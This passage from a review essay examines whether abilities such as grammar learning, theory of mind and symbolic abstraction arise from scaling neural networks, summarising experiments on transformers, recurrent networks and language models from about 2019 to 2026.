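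| What the grammar requires | Feed-forward | Loops | Loops with gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only certain short sequences occur | 96.5 | 95.5 | 97.8 |
| Certain sequences must also occur | 91.2 | 88.1 | 93.2 |
| Those sequences occur only once | 92.5 | 89.2 | 93.7 |
| They also occur in a set order | 92.7 | 90.3 | 93.4 |
| Sequences repeat in multiples of two or three | 86.8 | 87.1 | 89.6 |
| The second half corresponds to the first | 92.5 | 91.6 | 95.5 |
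| Three runs correspond to one another | 92.8 | 93.2 | 96.5 |

Gated networks did best on every grammar, and their advantage was largest on the last three. They reduced the error rate only from 7.3% to 6.6% on the grammar with a set order, but from 7.2% to 3.5% on the hardest grammar. The paper's text and table are inconsistent about whether networks with loops but no gates did better or worse than feed-forward networks on the hardest grammar.

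Voudouris and colleagues compare the unstable training of the ungated networks to a barrier between two stages of evolution. A design with loops may be better once it works, but it might be hard for a lineage to evolve. Gates made the networks easier to train.

The team calls the change from feed-forward to recurrent networks qualitative, partly because only recurrent networks can take in a string piece by piece. That difference is built into the design, and a recurrent network had no advantage when it received all 12 letters at once. The higher scores are more informative, but the comparison isn't perfectly even because a gated unit has about three times as many incoming connections as an ungated one. Some of the gain may come from the extra parameters.

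The scores also don't show a gap that a larger network couldn't close, because at a fixed length even a feed-forward network can in principle learn any of these grammars. And the recurrent networks didn't always use the memory they had. When they received only a few letters at a time, they did very poorly on the fifth grammar, which needs no stack. Voudouris and colleagues suspect that 12 letters were too few to make the repeating pattern clear. Their results are good evidence that structure affects what a network of a given size can learn, which is a weaker claim than that the networks differ in computational class.

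Lamination made almost no difference. Laminated networks scored within about half a percentage point of the others on every grammar, and slightly worse on the three hardest. This counts against the idea that any extra structure improves a network. The result is weaker evidence against lamination in animals, because the channels in these networks joined only at the final layer, while the parallel loops in a vertebrate brain influence one another throughout. Voudouris and colleagues suggest that separate channels help only if something coordinates them, or only on other tasks, such as building long sequences of actions.

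An earlier study, *Which Neural Network Architecture matches Human Behavior in Artificial Grammar Learning?* (Alamia, Gauducheau and colleagues, 2019), tested 56 people and both types of network on four grammars from three ranks. After about 500 examples, the people and both types of network had learned to some extent, and the recurrent networks came closer to human performance at every rank. The paper also cites an experiment in which people learned grammars equally well regardless of rank. A grammar's rank is therefore a poor guide to how hard people find it when the strings are short.

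### Five cups and a fixed number of layers

Transformers don't fit neatly on the hierarchy. An attention head can average over a whole text, so a transformer can compare the number of a's, b's and c's in a string without a stack or a tape. But it may be unable to do some things a very small finite-state machine can.

A ball is under one of five cups, and a list gives instructions such as "swap cups 2 and 5". A machine with five states, one for each position of the ball, can follow a list of any length without error by changing state after each swap. A transformer that has to answer at once can't work through the swaps one by one if there are more swaps than it has layers.

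In 2023 William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a simple kind of circuit can compute anything that a transformer with a fixed number of layers computes in one pass. The circuit also has a fixed number of layers, and its gates only check whether enough of their inputs are on. The proof assumes that the precision of the numbers inside the transformer grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length. Most experts believe that circuits of this kind can't solve the five-cup problem for lists of every length, but nobody has proved it. If they are right, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve it in one pass either, however it is trained.

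A transformer can still solve some problems with fewer layers than the problem has steps. Klein's *What do Language Models Model?* (2025) describes work by Bingbin Liu and colleagues on shortcuts, which use parallel processing to find a machine's states in far fewer steps than the machine takes. For example, a machine might go into state A whenever it reads 0 and state B whenever it reads 1. Its state depends only on the latest symbol, so a transformer can work out the state at every position simultaneously.

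Liu and colleagues showed that many finite-state machines have shortcuts, some much less obvious than this one. The shortcut for tracking a ball under four cups needs only a fixed number of layers. With five cups, the possible rearrangements form what mathematicians call a non-solvable group, and no such shortcut is known. The fifth cup adds only one state to the machine but apparently puts the problem in a different class.

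Adding layers helps a great deal, however, and far more than making them wider. A network can combine each pair of neighbouring swaps into a single rearrangement, then combine pairs of those, and so on. A list of 1,000 swaps takes about ten rounds, and a list of a million about 20. Merrill and Sabharwal showed in 2025 that a transformer whose depth grows this slowly can imitate any finite-state machine. No fixed number of layers is enough for every list, but a modest increase in depth can raise the limit from thousands of swaps to millions.

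A chain of thought avoids the limit in another way. The model writes down the ball's position after each swap, then reads what it has written and deals with the next swap. Merrill and Sabharwal also worked out how much this adds:

- If the number of written steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the model gains little.
- If it grows in proportion to the length, the model can imitate any finite-state machine.
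- If it can grow as any fixed power of the length, such as its square or cube, the model can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows in this way.

The same network, with the same parameters, therefore seems to belong to a lower class when it must answer immediately and a higher one when it can write before answering. Since writing changes the control flow, this difference is a good candidate for a step that depends on architecture rather than size. But the proofs show only that suitable parameters exist, and training may not find them.

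### Learning from short strings

A network that has learned a rule should be able to apply it to longer strings than those it trained on. In 2022 Grégoire Delétang and colleagues tested this with 20,910 networks on 15 tasks from different levels of the hierarchy, using training strings of up to 40 symbols and test strings of up to 500.

Simple recurrent networks and transformers failed to generalise on tasks above the finite-state rank, and transformers failed on some finite-state tasks too. LSTMs, another type of gated recurrent network, managed finite-state tasks and some that required counting. Only networks with an added stack or tape generalised on tasks from the higher ranks. Many of the networks that failed had fitted the training strings perfectly, and more data or training didn't help. This is better evidence for discrete steps than the 12-letter experiment, because adding the right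 kind of memory allowed networks to generalise where more training on the same design did not.

Having the right memory doesn't guarantee success, though. *Sequential Structure All the Way Down* reports that every architecture tested on SymSeqBench, a set of tests its author helped develop, failed to generalise systematically even on finite-state grammars. The networks had learned which symbols belonged at which positions. The post gives no scores, so it is weak evidence. It also conflicts with Delétang's experiment, in which recurrent networks succeeded. Differences in the tasks or the training could explain the conflict.

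*Theory of Neural Language Models*, a report on a July 2025 research seminar in Germany, lists related questions that participants wanted to study. These include how transformers and recurrent networks compare in what they can compute and learn, and how the failures that theory predicts show up in practice.

### Every brain is finite

The proofs describe machines that can receive inputs of any length. But every brain and computer has a fixed memory, so strictly speaking they are all finite-state machines, and none could match a's with b's for every *n*. A defender of the continuous view can therefore argue that, in practice, machines of different classes differ only in how far they can extend a rule, which is a matter of degree.

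Klein makes a similar point about language models. A transformer can read only a limited amount of text at once, so in principle a lookup table with an entry for every possible text could replace it. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the table would need about 10⁴⁷ entries for texts of just ten tokens. Klein suggests that transformers work because a much smaller finite-state machine can produce text like their training data, and because they find shortcuts for imitating it. He calls this part of the argument speculative, and he archived the paper as a draft he was not entirely happy with.

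The usual reply is that the classes still matter for efficiency. Suppose a machine has to check whether the second half of a string, written in a six-letter alphabet, mirrors the first. Without a stack, it needs a different state for every possible first half. That means 6⁶, or 46,656, states for strings of 12 letters and 6¹², or about 2.2 billion, for strings of 24. A pushdown machine uses the same few instructions for both lengths and only needs a taller stack for the longer strings.

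However, a network doesn't need many units to have a large number of states. With 32 units that can each be on or off, there are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible combinations. The hard part is specifying what to do in each state. If the units work as a stack, one rule covers all the states. Otherwise, the learner may have to discover billions of separate rules, and it will never encounter enough strings to do that. The efficiency argument is therefore about generalisation. A mind with the right organisation can learn a rule from short examples and apply it to long ones, whereas a mind without it has to learn each length more or less from scratch.

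This reply is convincing, but it weakens the original claim. With far more training or circuitry, a mind of the lower class could do the task at any given length. For the continuous view to explain the difference, growth would have to supply the organisation as well as the storage, as Rodriguez and Granger's account of the hippocampus implies it might.

Researchers could test for the organisation by giving a subject more memory without teaching it anything new. Someone who can't follow five nested phrases by ear can check them with pencil and paper, so the failure comes from limited memory, not a missing rule. An experimenter could similarly keep a record of the unfinished brackets on the screen for a crow. If the crow could then handle sequences much longer than three pairs without further training, it would probably have a general rule.

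## Whether theory of mind arises from scaling alone, 2023 to 2026

Theory of mind has no definition as exact as a formal grammar's, so nobody can prove how large a network must be before it can attribute beliefs. Researchers have to test for it instead, and they began with false-belief tasks, a kind of story that psychologists use with children. Kosinski (2023), in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, gave 40 of these tasks to successive language models. Models from before 2020 solved almost none. The first version of the largest GPT-3 model solved about 40%, comparable to children aged three and a half, and the second solved 70%, comparable to six-year-olds. Kosinski suggested that theory of mind may have emerged as the models learned to predict text, without anyone building it in.

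Half of the tasks resembled the story about the doll and the marble, and the other half involved misleading labels. In one of the label tasks, a bag full of popcorn is labeled "chocolate". Sam has never seen the bag before and can't see inside, and she reads the label. The model then has to complete a sentence about what Sam believes is in the bag. GPT-3.5, the most successful model in the study, gave the right answer, "chocolate", a probability of 99%.

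Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, changed the story so that the bag was transparent. Sam can now see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still gave "chocolate" a probability of 95%. Other changes that should have mattered made little difference either:

| Change to the story | What Sam should believe is in the bag | Probability of "chocolate" |
|---|---|---|
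| None | Chocolate | 99% |
| The bag is transparent | Popcorn | 95% |
| Sam can't read | Nothing in particular | 98% |
| A friend has told Sam that the bag contains popcorn, and she believes him | Popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Popcorn | 87% |

Ullman argued that such failures should count for more than a high average. If a machine answers 100 small multiplications correctly but can't multiply 213 by 261, it has probably memorised answers without learning how to multiply.

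Kosinski (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, replied that Ullman had altered only two of the 40 tasks, and that a model might fail because it doesn't understand transparency. Macphail had raised the same kind of doubt about animals that fail tests. Kosinski's point about transparency is a reasonable defence for the transparent bag, but it doesn't explain the errors about the friend or Sam's own label.

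Kosinski also made the test much stricter. Each task now included three control stories in which the character's belief is true, for example because Sam looks inside the bag. Each of the four stories had a reversed version, with chocolate in a bag labelled "popcorn". A model solved a task only if it correctly answered all 16 questions, two for each of the eight stories. GPT-3.5's score fell from 90% to 60% when Kosinski revised the stories, and to 20% when he added the controls. GPT-4's score fell only from 95% to 75%, which still matched six-year-olds.

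Ullman was largely right about GPT-3.5, which often gave the false-belief answer whether or not the character had a false belief. GPT-4's score is harder to dismiss. The two models probably differ less than their scores do, because a task counts as solved only if all 16 answers are right. If the answers were independent, a model that got 90% of them right would solve about 20% of the tasks, and one that got 98% right would solve about 75%.

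### Models compared with 1,907 people

*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's LLaMA2-70B with people on five tests. Each model took each test in 15 separate chats, and about 50 people took each test. Further experiments brought the number of people to 1,907. On the false-belief test, people and models were all nearly perfect, even on newly written stories. Memorised wording can't explain the models' scores on those stories, although memorised plots might. GPT-4 also did better than people at recognising irony, understanding hints and explaining stories about things like misdirection.

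GPT-4 scored below people only on recognising a faux pas. In one story, Jill has just bought curtains, and Lisa tells her they are horrible. When the team asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, GPT-4 usually answered that it couldn't tell from the story. But when they asked whether it was more likely that she knew or didn't know, GPT-4 was right every time. It could evidently make the inference but usually didn't commit to it. The team suggests that this caution came from training meant to stop the model from making things up.

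LLaMA2-70B, by contrast, outscored people on the original faux pas test, where the right answer is always that the speaker didn't know. The team then wrote versions in which the speaker probably did know, and versions that gave no clue either way. LLaMA2-70B answered both in much the same way, so its high score probably came from a bias toward answering that the speaker didn't know.

Strachan and colleagues also tested alterations like Ullman's. The GPT models did poorly again, but the 757 people tested also failed on half of the alterations. Failing on an altered story therefore doesn't by itself show that someone lacks theory of mind. People may expect a familiar story to have its usual ending, and models may have learned the same expectation from text.

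### Altered and second-order stories since 2025

A 2025 analysis by Pi and colleagues, described in Keller and Eisenmann's *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), traced many of the models' errors on altered stories to gaps in what they know about the physical world. Many of the errors disappeared when the researchers spelled out what a detail such as a transparent bag implied. This result supports Kosinski's defence, but spelling out such details also makes the task easier, because working out what someone can see is part of working out what they believe.

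*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says that frontier models match people on many theory-of-mind tests, but that simple changes to the tests can still disrupt their performance. *Do large language models have a theory of mind?* (Pang, Pang and colleagues, 2025), a reply to Kosinski, recommends ruling out simpler explanations, such as associative learning, one at a time, as researchers do with animals. It concedes that Morgan's canon may lack justification, but adds that overlooking associative explanations is also a problem.

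Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, tested 41 models that anyone can download, using 12 scenarios in 16 versions each. The character sees someone move an object in half of the versions and is away during the move in the other half. People chose the right location 82.7% of the time, while the best model managed 74.5% and the average model 56.4% (guessing would give 50%). Only 14 of the models responded reliably to whether the character had seen the move. Seven models in a supplementary test, most of them with at least 70 billion parameters, scored no higher than 73.4%. The team did not test the most capable commercial models, so these results don't show that every language model performs worse than people.

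Second-order tests ask what one person thinks about another's belief. Suppose Ben thinks a cup is blue, and Anna knows it is really red. What colour does Anna think Ben thinks it is? Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, found that GPT-4o and other large commercial models answered such questions without error. Smaller models were less reliable. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was right 88% of the time when the story was about an object's properties, but only 57% to 65% when it was about an object that someone had moved. In stories about moved objects, it mostly chose between locations by the order in which the story mentioned them. The weakness Ullman found in GPT-3.5 therefore persists in at least some smaller models.

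### Describing a belief and predicting an action

Language models can give inconsistent answers to questions about what someone believes and what they will do. In another of Ullman's stories, Mark moves a cat from a basket to a box, leaves, and later comes home. GPT-3.5 gave a probability of 99% that Mark thinks the cat is in the basket, but only 54% that he will look for it there. Both answers are wrong, since Mark moved the cat himself, but a model that predicted his actions from a single representation of his belief should have given similar probabilities.

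Trott and colleagues found a more systematic difference. People and most models were more likely to choose an object's original location when a story ended with what John "thinks" than when it ended with where he "looks". The team suggests that "thinks" is itself a cue that the belief is false, since people often use the word that way. A question about what someone thinks can therefore make a false-belief task easier, even for a model that hasn't tracked who saw what.

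Predicting what someone will do is also different from responding sensibly to it. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) reports that doing well at the first, called literal theory of mind, does not guarantee the second, called functional theory of mind. For example, a player might correctly say that an opponent always chooses rock and still keep choosing scissors. Strachan and colleagues cite evidence that GPT models can reason accurately about beliefs but struggle to use this reasoning to make strategic decisions. Apes have a related weakness. They have looked in anticipation to where a mistaken person would search, but failed when they had to choose a container.

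A model that only describes beliefs correctly therefore has just part of theory of mind, however well it scores on stories.

### A slot for the colour and a switch for the point of view

Test scores can't show whether a model represents a character's belief separately from the facts. In 2024 Wentao Zhu and colleagues looked for such representations in two models with 7 billion parameters each. They used linear probes, simple classifiers that predict something from a weighted sum of a network's internal values. As *Agentic Large Language Models* recounts, the probes could separately recover what the main character believed and what was true in the story. When the researchers shifted the internal values in the directions the probes had found, the models' answers changed, including on tasks that weren't used to train the probes.

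Steele and colleagues studied what these representations do. They gave models short texts, such as one in which Anna believes a red cup is blue. To find where a model stores the colour, they ran the model on two texts with different colours and copied a small part of its internal state from one run to the other. If the model's answer changed to the other text's colour, the copied part carried the colour. An automatic search found the part for which this worked best.

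They found that the model keeps the colour in what they call a value slot, which doesn't record whether the colour is real or only believed. A search trained on questions about Anna's belief found a part of the model that also controlled answers about the real colour, with about 87% to 95% of its usual effect.

Another part of the internal state, at the end of the question, determines whether the model reports the believed colour or the real one. The team calls this part a router. When the team copied in a belief router from a text about a different object, the model always changed its answer from the cup's real colour to the colour Anna believed it was, and never gave the colour from the other text. The real colour has its own router, and neither router works well in place of the other.

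A harder case requires the model to work out the belief. Anna paints a cup blue and Ben then paints it red, but Carol sees only Anna. The team combines its own results with earlier work by Nikhil Prakash and colleagues, which suggests these steps:

1. As the model reads, it links each painter, the cup and the colour.
2. When it reaches the question about Carol's belief, it looks back to the action that Carol saw.
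3. It retrieves the colour from that action, blue, and puts it in the slot.
4. The router selects Carol's belief over the real colour, and the model answers "blue".

When the team changed the text so that Carol saw Ben instead, the answer changed in about 99% of cases. But they didn't identify the components that compute what Carol saw, so this step is less well understood than the slot and the routers.

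These experiments also show that a model may not use information that a probe can find in it. At the word for a colour, a probe perfectly distinguished believed colours from real ones, yet the slot didn't use this information. Interventions can mislead too, because a flexible search may change the answer through a mechanism the model never uses by itself. To check for this, the team removed the belief router while OLMo-2-7B was answering normally. The model's accuracy on belief questions fell from 96% to zero, whereas removing a random part of the same size had almost no effect.

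Sloman had argued that understanding someone who believes in fairies requires an architecture that can store the belief and block its normal uses. The router does something similar, and it developed through training in a network that nobody had designed to do this. This counts against the idea that such a mechanism must be built in. But the texts were very short, and the questions were about colours or materials, not about what anyone would do.

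### Size, instruction tuning and written steps

Kosinski's results can't separate the effect of size from the effect of training. He lists all three versions of the largest GPT-3 model at 175 billion parameters, but in the original test they solved about 40%, 70% and 90% of the tasks. Under the stricter rules, the first version solved none, the second 5% and the third 20%. Changes in training must have caused most of this improvement. GPT-4 did better than all three, but its size is unknown and its training was also different.

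Trott and colleagues separated these factors statistically. Among their 41 models, a tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a gain of about 8 percentage points in accuracy. After accounting for size, they found no significant effect of the amount of training text or instruction tuning. This is evidence that size matters, but the models came from five families with different training data, and the three factors together explained less than half of the variation in accuracy. The best model had 13 billion parameters and did better than a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family.

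Steele and colleagues compare models more closely, within one family, Qwen2.5. When a text gave both Anna's belief and the real colour, the 7-billion-parameter model at first tended to repeat whichever colour came last. After four solved examples in the prompt, it answered 95% of the belief questions correctly. The same examples made the 3-billion-parameter model worse at these questions, because it began to rely on a shortcut based on sentence order. Examples in a prompt don't change a model's parameters, so the difference between the two models is unlikely to come from instruction tuning or from how the team asked the question.

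Size mattered less than it first seemed to in the stories about who saw which painter. The 3-billion-parameter model was right 87% of the time, but its accuracy depended heavily on which painter came last. With four examples, it still scored 87%, and the order of the painters no longer mattered. The smaller model could already work out what someone had seen, but it needed the examples to do so reliably.

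Instruction tuning had its largest effect on second-order questions. The 7-billion Qwen model gave these results:

| Training and prompt | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Text prediction only, plain question | 9% |
| Text prediction only, with solved examples | 11% |
| Text prediction only, with the two steps of reasoning set out in the prompt | About 99% |
| Instruction tuning, plain question | 94% |

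Guessing between the two colours would give 50%. The model without instruction tuning scored much lower because it usually gave the real colour, as young children do on false-belief tasks. Strachan and colleagues had suggested that such tasks are easier for language models because they have no view of the world to set aside. But these errors suggest that models also have to overcome a strong tendency to report the facts.

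The third row shows that the model could already combine the two steps before instruction tuning. Tuning seems mainly to have made it do so without prompting. The value slot was also nearly the same before and after tuning, which suggests that tuning used an existing mechanism. But neither instruction tuning nor size was enough by itself. Tuned models well below 7 billion parameters still failed, and even the 32-billion-parameter model failed the plain question without tuning.

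The steps in the prompt resemble a chain of thought, but the researchers wrote them, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model would have come up with them on its own. None of these studies isolates the effect of reinforcement learning, in which a model receives rewards for good answers. Many recent models combine reinforcement learning with long chains of thought, so their success on theory-of-mind tests is weak evidence about the effect of size. A better experiment would give models of several sizes the same reinforcement learning, then test each one with and without a chain of thought.

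The best evidence for scaling alone is therefore the difference between the two smaller Qwen models on questions where belief and fact conflict. The result is narrow because it comes from one model family and one kind of text. The ability also seems to have still been unreliable at 7 billion parameters, where the model met the team's standard of accuracy on only one of five sets of texts, while the 14-billion-parameter model met it on all five. This looks more like a gradual improvement in reliability than a sudden step, though three sizes are too few to be sure. Either way, a larger model of the same kind gained the ability, so by the strict definition the ability doesn't separate two step-classes.

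### What the models learned from human text

All these models learned from text by people who already had theory of mind. Stories, gossip and news are full of people who are mistaken about something, and a model that tracks their beliefs can better predict what comes next. Kosinski considers this central to his explanation. But someone who believes in step-classes can object that an ape with a larger brain would have no such text to learn from. On this view, the models show that a large enough network can acquire theory of mind from those who have it, but not that growth would produce it where nobody has it yet.

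Size still matters despite this objection. Small models also learn from human text but often fail where larger ones succeed, so the text isn't enough by itself. Children learn from other people too. Kosinski cites evidence that people with very little exposure to language develop theory of mind later, and that children who take part in family discussions tend to be better at it. If learning from others disqualified the models, it would also raise doubts about how much of the human ability comes from the brain alone.

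*Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks* explains how researchers can test whether exposure to language is enough to produce theory of mind in people. If the probabilities that a model learns from text fully account for people's answers on false-belief tasks, language exposure could in principle be enough. If people respond to what a character knows in ways those probabilities don't predict, they probably also rely on something else, such as other experience or an innate mechanism.

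Trott and colleagues applied this test to all 41 models, and none fully accounted for the human answers. People were much more sensitive than any model to whether a character had seen an object move, even though the models had learned from far more text than a person encounters in a lifetime. By contrast, the effect of the word "thinks" was about as large in people as in a typical model. So learning from text can explain how people respond to that word, but in these models it didn't fully explain how people keep track of what others know. A more capable model might still close the gap.

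The objection is strongest when applied to evolution. The first humans or earlier apes to understand false beliefs can't have learned the idea from others' descriptions, because nobody had it yet. Today's apes have no such descriptions either, yet some of them seem to anticipate what a mistaken person will do. Language models can't show how the ability first arose, because they are trained on text written by people who already had it.

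Researchers could test more directly whether scaling alone produces theory of mind by training networks of several sizes in a simulated world, without any human text. The networks would compete for hidden food, and each would see only part of what happened, so predicting where a misinformed rival would search would help them find it first. If only the larger networks learned to do this, and could still do it with new hiding places and new obstacles to sight, scaling would have produced part of theory of mind without human examples to copy.

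## Whether symbolic abstraction arises from scaling alone, 2023 to 2026

Keith Holyoak co-wrote *Darwin's mistake* (2008), which argued that only humans reason about the roles that things play in relations. Analogies are a common test of this ability, because the solver has to find a relation among some items and apply it to others. In 2022, Webb, Holyoak and Lu gave such a test to GPT-3, a network that nobody had designed to represent roles. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* reported that GPT-3 did as well as college students or better on most of the problems. The study, which *Nature Human Behaviour* published in 2023, started a dispute about whether language models reason abstractly or only imitate their training text.

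In one type of problem, the solver fills in the last cell of a grid of digits. If the rows are 3 8 4, then 8 4 3, then 4 3 and a blank, the answer is 8, because every row contains the same three digits. Webb and colleagues invented this format for the study, so GPT-3 can't have memorised the answers. It did better than the average of 40 students on every type of grid, though the best student made no mistakes. In another type of problem, the solver sees abcd change to abce and has to change ijkl in the same way, to ijkm. GPT-3 could even apply such a rule to words, for example by continuing "cold, cool, warm" with "hot".

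GPT-3's weakest results were on stories. The task was to read one story and choose which of two others had the same pattern of causes, which requires comparing relations between relations. People were clearly better at this, and GPT-3 was not reliably above chance when the stories had different characters and settings. GPT-4 did better in a preliminary test.

The study also gives early evidence that size wasn't the only cause. Webb and colleagues compared four versions of GPT-3, all built from the same 175-billion-parameter model. The original, trained only to predict web text, did fairly well on word analogies such as "love is to hate as rich is to poor". A version trained further on computer code did well on grids and letter strings but was close to chance on word analogies. The best version overall had also learned from examples of good answers and from human ratings. The researchers credit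 the code for the success with grids and letters, since programs also consist of simple characters in regular patterns.

### Unfamiliar alphabets and a moved blank

Someone who understands the rule that changes abcd to abce should be able to use it with an alphabet they have never seen. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested this by giving people and GPT models a fictional alphabet with each problem. Some alphabets had between 2 and 20 letters out of place. If e and m swap places, for example, the letter after d is m, so abcd changes to abcm, and ijkl should change to ijke. Other alphabets used symbols instead of letters.

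On the simplest problems, people were right 75% of the time across all the alphabets, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%. People did about as well with strange alphabets as with the normal one, whereas the models did much worse with the strange ones, especially those made of symbols. On harder problems, such as those that also reversed the order of the letters, the gap between people and models was smaller because people struggled too. With three such complications, people were right 26% of the time and GPT-4 20%.

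Lewis and Mitchell also changed the digit grids in two ways. They moved the blank to a random cell, or they replaced the digits with symbols. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| | Original grids | Blank moved | Symbols for digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5 | 77.1 | 70.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.3 | 48.0 | 79.0 |
| GPT-4 | 81.0 | 47.7 | 79.2 |

The symbols made almost no difference, so the models could apply these rules to new items, which is what symbolic abstraction requires. But moving the blank lowered their scores by more than 30 points. A likely reason is that when the last cell is empty, the answer is also the next piece of text, so the model only has to continue the pattern. GPT-4 correctly located the blank in all nine grids used to test this, so it had understood the format. Its rule seems to have been abstract about the items but dependent on their order.

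Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the models' problem with fictional alphabets was counting. Using such an alphabet requires working out each letter's position in a list, which language models do badly. GPT-4 did about as well as people when it could write and run code to look up the positions, but significantly worse without code.

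This may be partly right, but the experiment changed more than GPT-4's ability to count. The researchers told GPT-4 without code to give only the answer, whereas the version with code usually wrote out its reasoning first. The improvement could therefore have come from the written reasoning, the code or both. Lewis and Mitchell had also found that the models could usually name the next letter in a fictional alphabet when asked directly, so counting is a less convincing explanation for errors on the simplest problems.

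These results are now mainly of historical interest because the models are several generations old. Newer models that reason at length before answering scored between 83% and 91% on the analogy questions in *Evaluating the Logical Reasoning Abilities of Large Reasoning Models* (2025). Those questions didn't use unfamiliar alphabets, so they don't repeat Lewis and Mitchell's test. Both sides also tried to infer a mechanism from scores, but different mechanisms can produce the same score.

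### How Llama3-70B turns words into variables

Taylor Webb and another group then looked for the mechanism inside Llama3-70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025, *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*). They gave it two complete examples of a pattern and one incomplete example, such as "cat lamp cat", "river moon river" and "spoon cloud". The pattern here is ABA, so the next word should be "spoon". Other problems used the pattern ABB. The words were random, so the model couldn't rely on associations between them, but it was still right 95% of the time.

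According to Yang and colleagues, three kinds of attention head do the work in turn:

1. *Symbol abstraction heads*, in the early layers, compare the words within each example. At the second "cat", they find that it matches the first word. They record the position of the matching word instead of the word itself, so "cat" now carries a label meaning "same as the first item", which is the variable A. "River" gets the same label in the next example.
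2. *Symbolic induction heads*, in the middle layers, work with these labels. At the end of the incomplete example, they look back to the last item of each complete one, find the label A both times, and predict that A comes next.
3. *Retrieval heads*, in the later layers, look for the word that fills role A in the incomplete example. They find "spoon", which the model then gives as its answer.

The ordinary induction heads that form early in training can't do this alone, because they need an earlier copy of the current word, and "cloud" hasn't occurred before. Yang and colleagues found that the heads that continue patterns of variables are mostly different from the heads that continue patterns of words.

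The main evidence comes from an experiment in which the researchers copied the output of the early heads from one text to another. "Cat lamp cat" follows ABA and "lamp cat cat" follows ABB, but both end in "cat". Copying the output at this last word shifted the model's preference towards the answer that the other rule required. Copying information about the word alone should have had no effect, so the output must also have carried the word's role. A similar test identified the retrieval heads by keeping the rule the same and swapping the words in the last example.

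The team also removed heads of each kind, starting with those that had the largest effects, and the probability of the correct answer soon fell to zero. When they instead removed the least involved heads from the same layers, the probability fell to zero only after they had removed almost all the heads in the model. So the model needs all three kinds of head for this task.

The variables aren't perfectly abstract, though, because the outputs of the first two kinds of head still contain some information about the particular words. Yang and colleagues suggest that this could explain why models reason better about some subjects than others. People's reasoning also depends on the subject, so this imperfection doesn't clearly distinguish the model from a human mind.

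A more serious limitation is that the task is simple. Psychologists have used the same patterns to argue that seven-month-old infants learn abstract rules, but a subject only needs to notice which items repeat, and nothing in the pattern corresponds to a role such as "lover". Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli raised the same objection about tamarins. However, the model can't succeed just by detecting how varied the items are, an explanation that fits many animals' success at relational matching. ABA and ABB each contain two identical items and one different item, so they have the same entropy, and the model has to represent which positions match to tell them apart.

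The circuit is therefore good evidence of a simple form of binding. Yang and colleagues examined a finished model that had learned from an enormous amount of text, so their results show little about how the model acquired this ability. They did not determine how much of it came from the transformer's design, which has a built-in way of comparing items.

### Training networks from scratch

Li and Webb (2026) investigated this in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* by training their own networks on the ABA and ABB patterns. Each sequence contained one complete example and the first two items of another, and the network had to supply the last item. The standard network was a transformer with 12 layers and about 90 million parameters. Its training data consisted of sequences of arbitrary tokens, with no human text.

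The transformers developed symbol abstraction heads much like those in Llama3-70B, but they used the output of these heads differently. They kept the two items of the incomplete example in separate parts of their internal state, one for role A and one for role B. Over several layers, they then transformed this state so that the item required by the rule was where the output stage would read it. Li and Webb did not find the larger model's symbolic induction heads or retrieval heads in these transformers.

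To measure how far a network relied on abstract roles, Li and Webb calculated its average internal state at the third item for each rule. They then took its state on a new ABA sequence, subtracted the ABA average and added the ABB average. If the network represents the rule separately from the items, it should now give the answer for ABB. They call the share of cases in which it does so the flip rate.

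They varied the training data in four ways:

| What they varied | Least varied data | Flip rate | Most varied data | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of different training sequences | 200 | About 0% | 100,000 or more | 100% |
| Number of different tokens | 50 | 0% | 500 or more | Close to 100% |
| Number of rules | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |
| Share of tokens that always had the same role | All | About 0% | None | 98% |

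The result for 200 sequences isn't surprising, because those networks memorised their training data and failed on new sequences. The other rows are more informative. When every token always had the same role, for example, the networks were almost perfect on new sequences of the same kind. But those with a vocabulary of 100 tokens had only learned which tokens were A and which were B, so they failed when the researchers reversed these roles. Networks with a large vocabulary still succeeded, probably because learning one rule was easier than learning each token's role separately.

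The comparison between two rules and ten is harder to interpret, because the patterns in the ten-rule case also had five items instead of three. The extra length might account for some of the increase in the flip rate.

Networks with few tokens sometimes lost their shortcut later in training. When Li and Webb kept training these networks long after they had become accurate, the flip rate rose sharply. As in grokking, a different mechanism seems to have taken over late in training. But in grokking, accuracy on new questions suddenly improves. These networks were already answering new sequences correctly, so accuracy alone would not have shown the change.

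### Size, data or architecture

The design of the network mattered little. Li and Webb removed several features of the transformer that seemed useful for handling symbols. In one version, they replaced the standard comparison between items with a small network that had to learn how to compare them. This version had an average flip rate of about 90%, and the other altered transformers reached 100%. They also trained a plain feed-forward network with no attention heads. It reached 100% in all five runs, but needed about 40,000 training steps, compared with about 20,000 for the transformer.

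Size mattered too. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens, the standard transformer learned to answer correctly long before it developed the symbolic mechanism. Unexpectedly, a much smaller one, with two layers and about half a million parameters, already had a flip rate of 96% when it became accurate, though it took longer to reach that point. Li and Webb suggest that the small network lacked the capacity for the statistical shortcut and so had to learn the rule. The comparison covered only two sizes and one vocabulary, but it shows that a network doesn't have to be large to bind items to roles.

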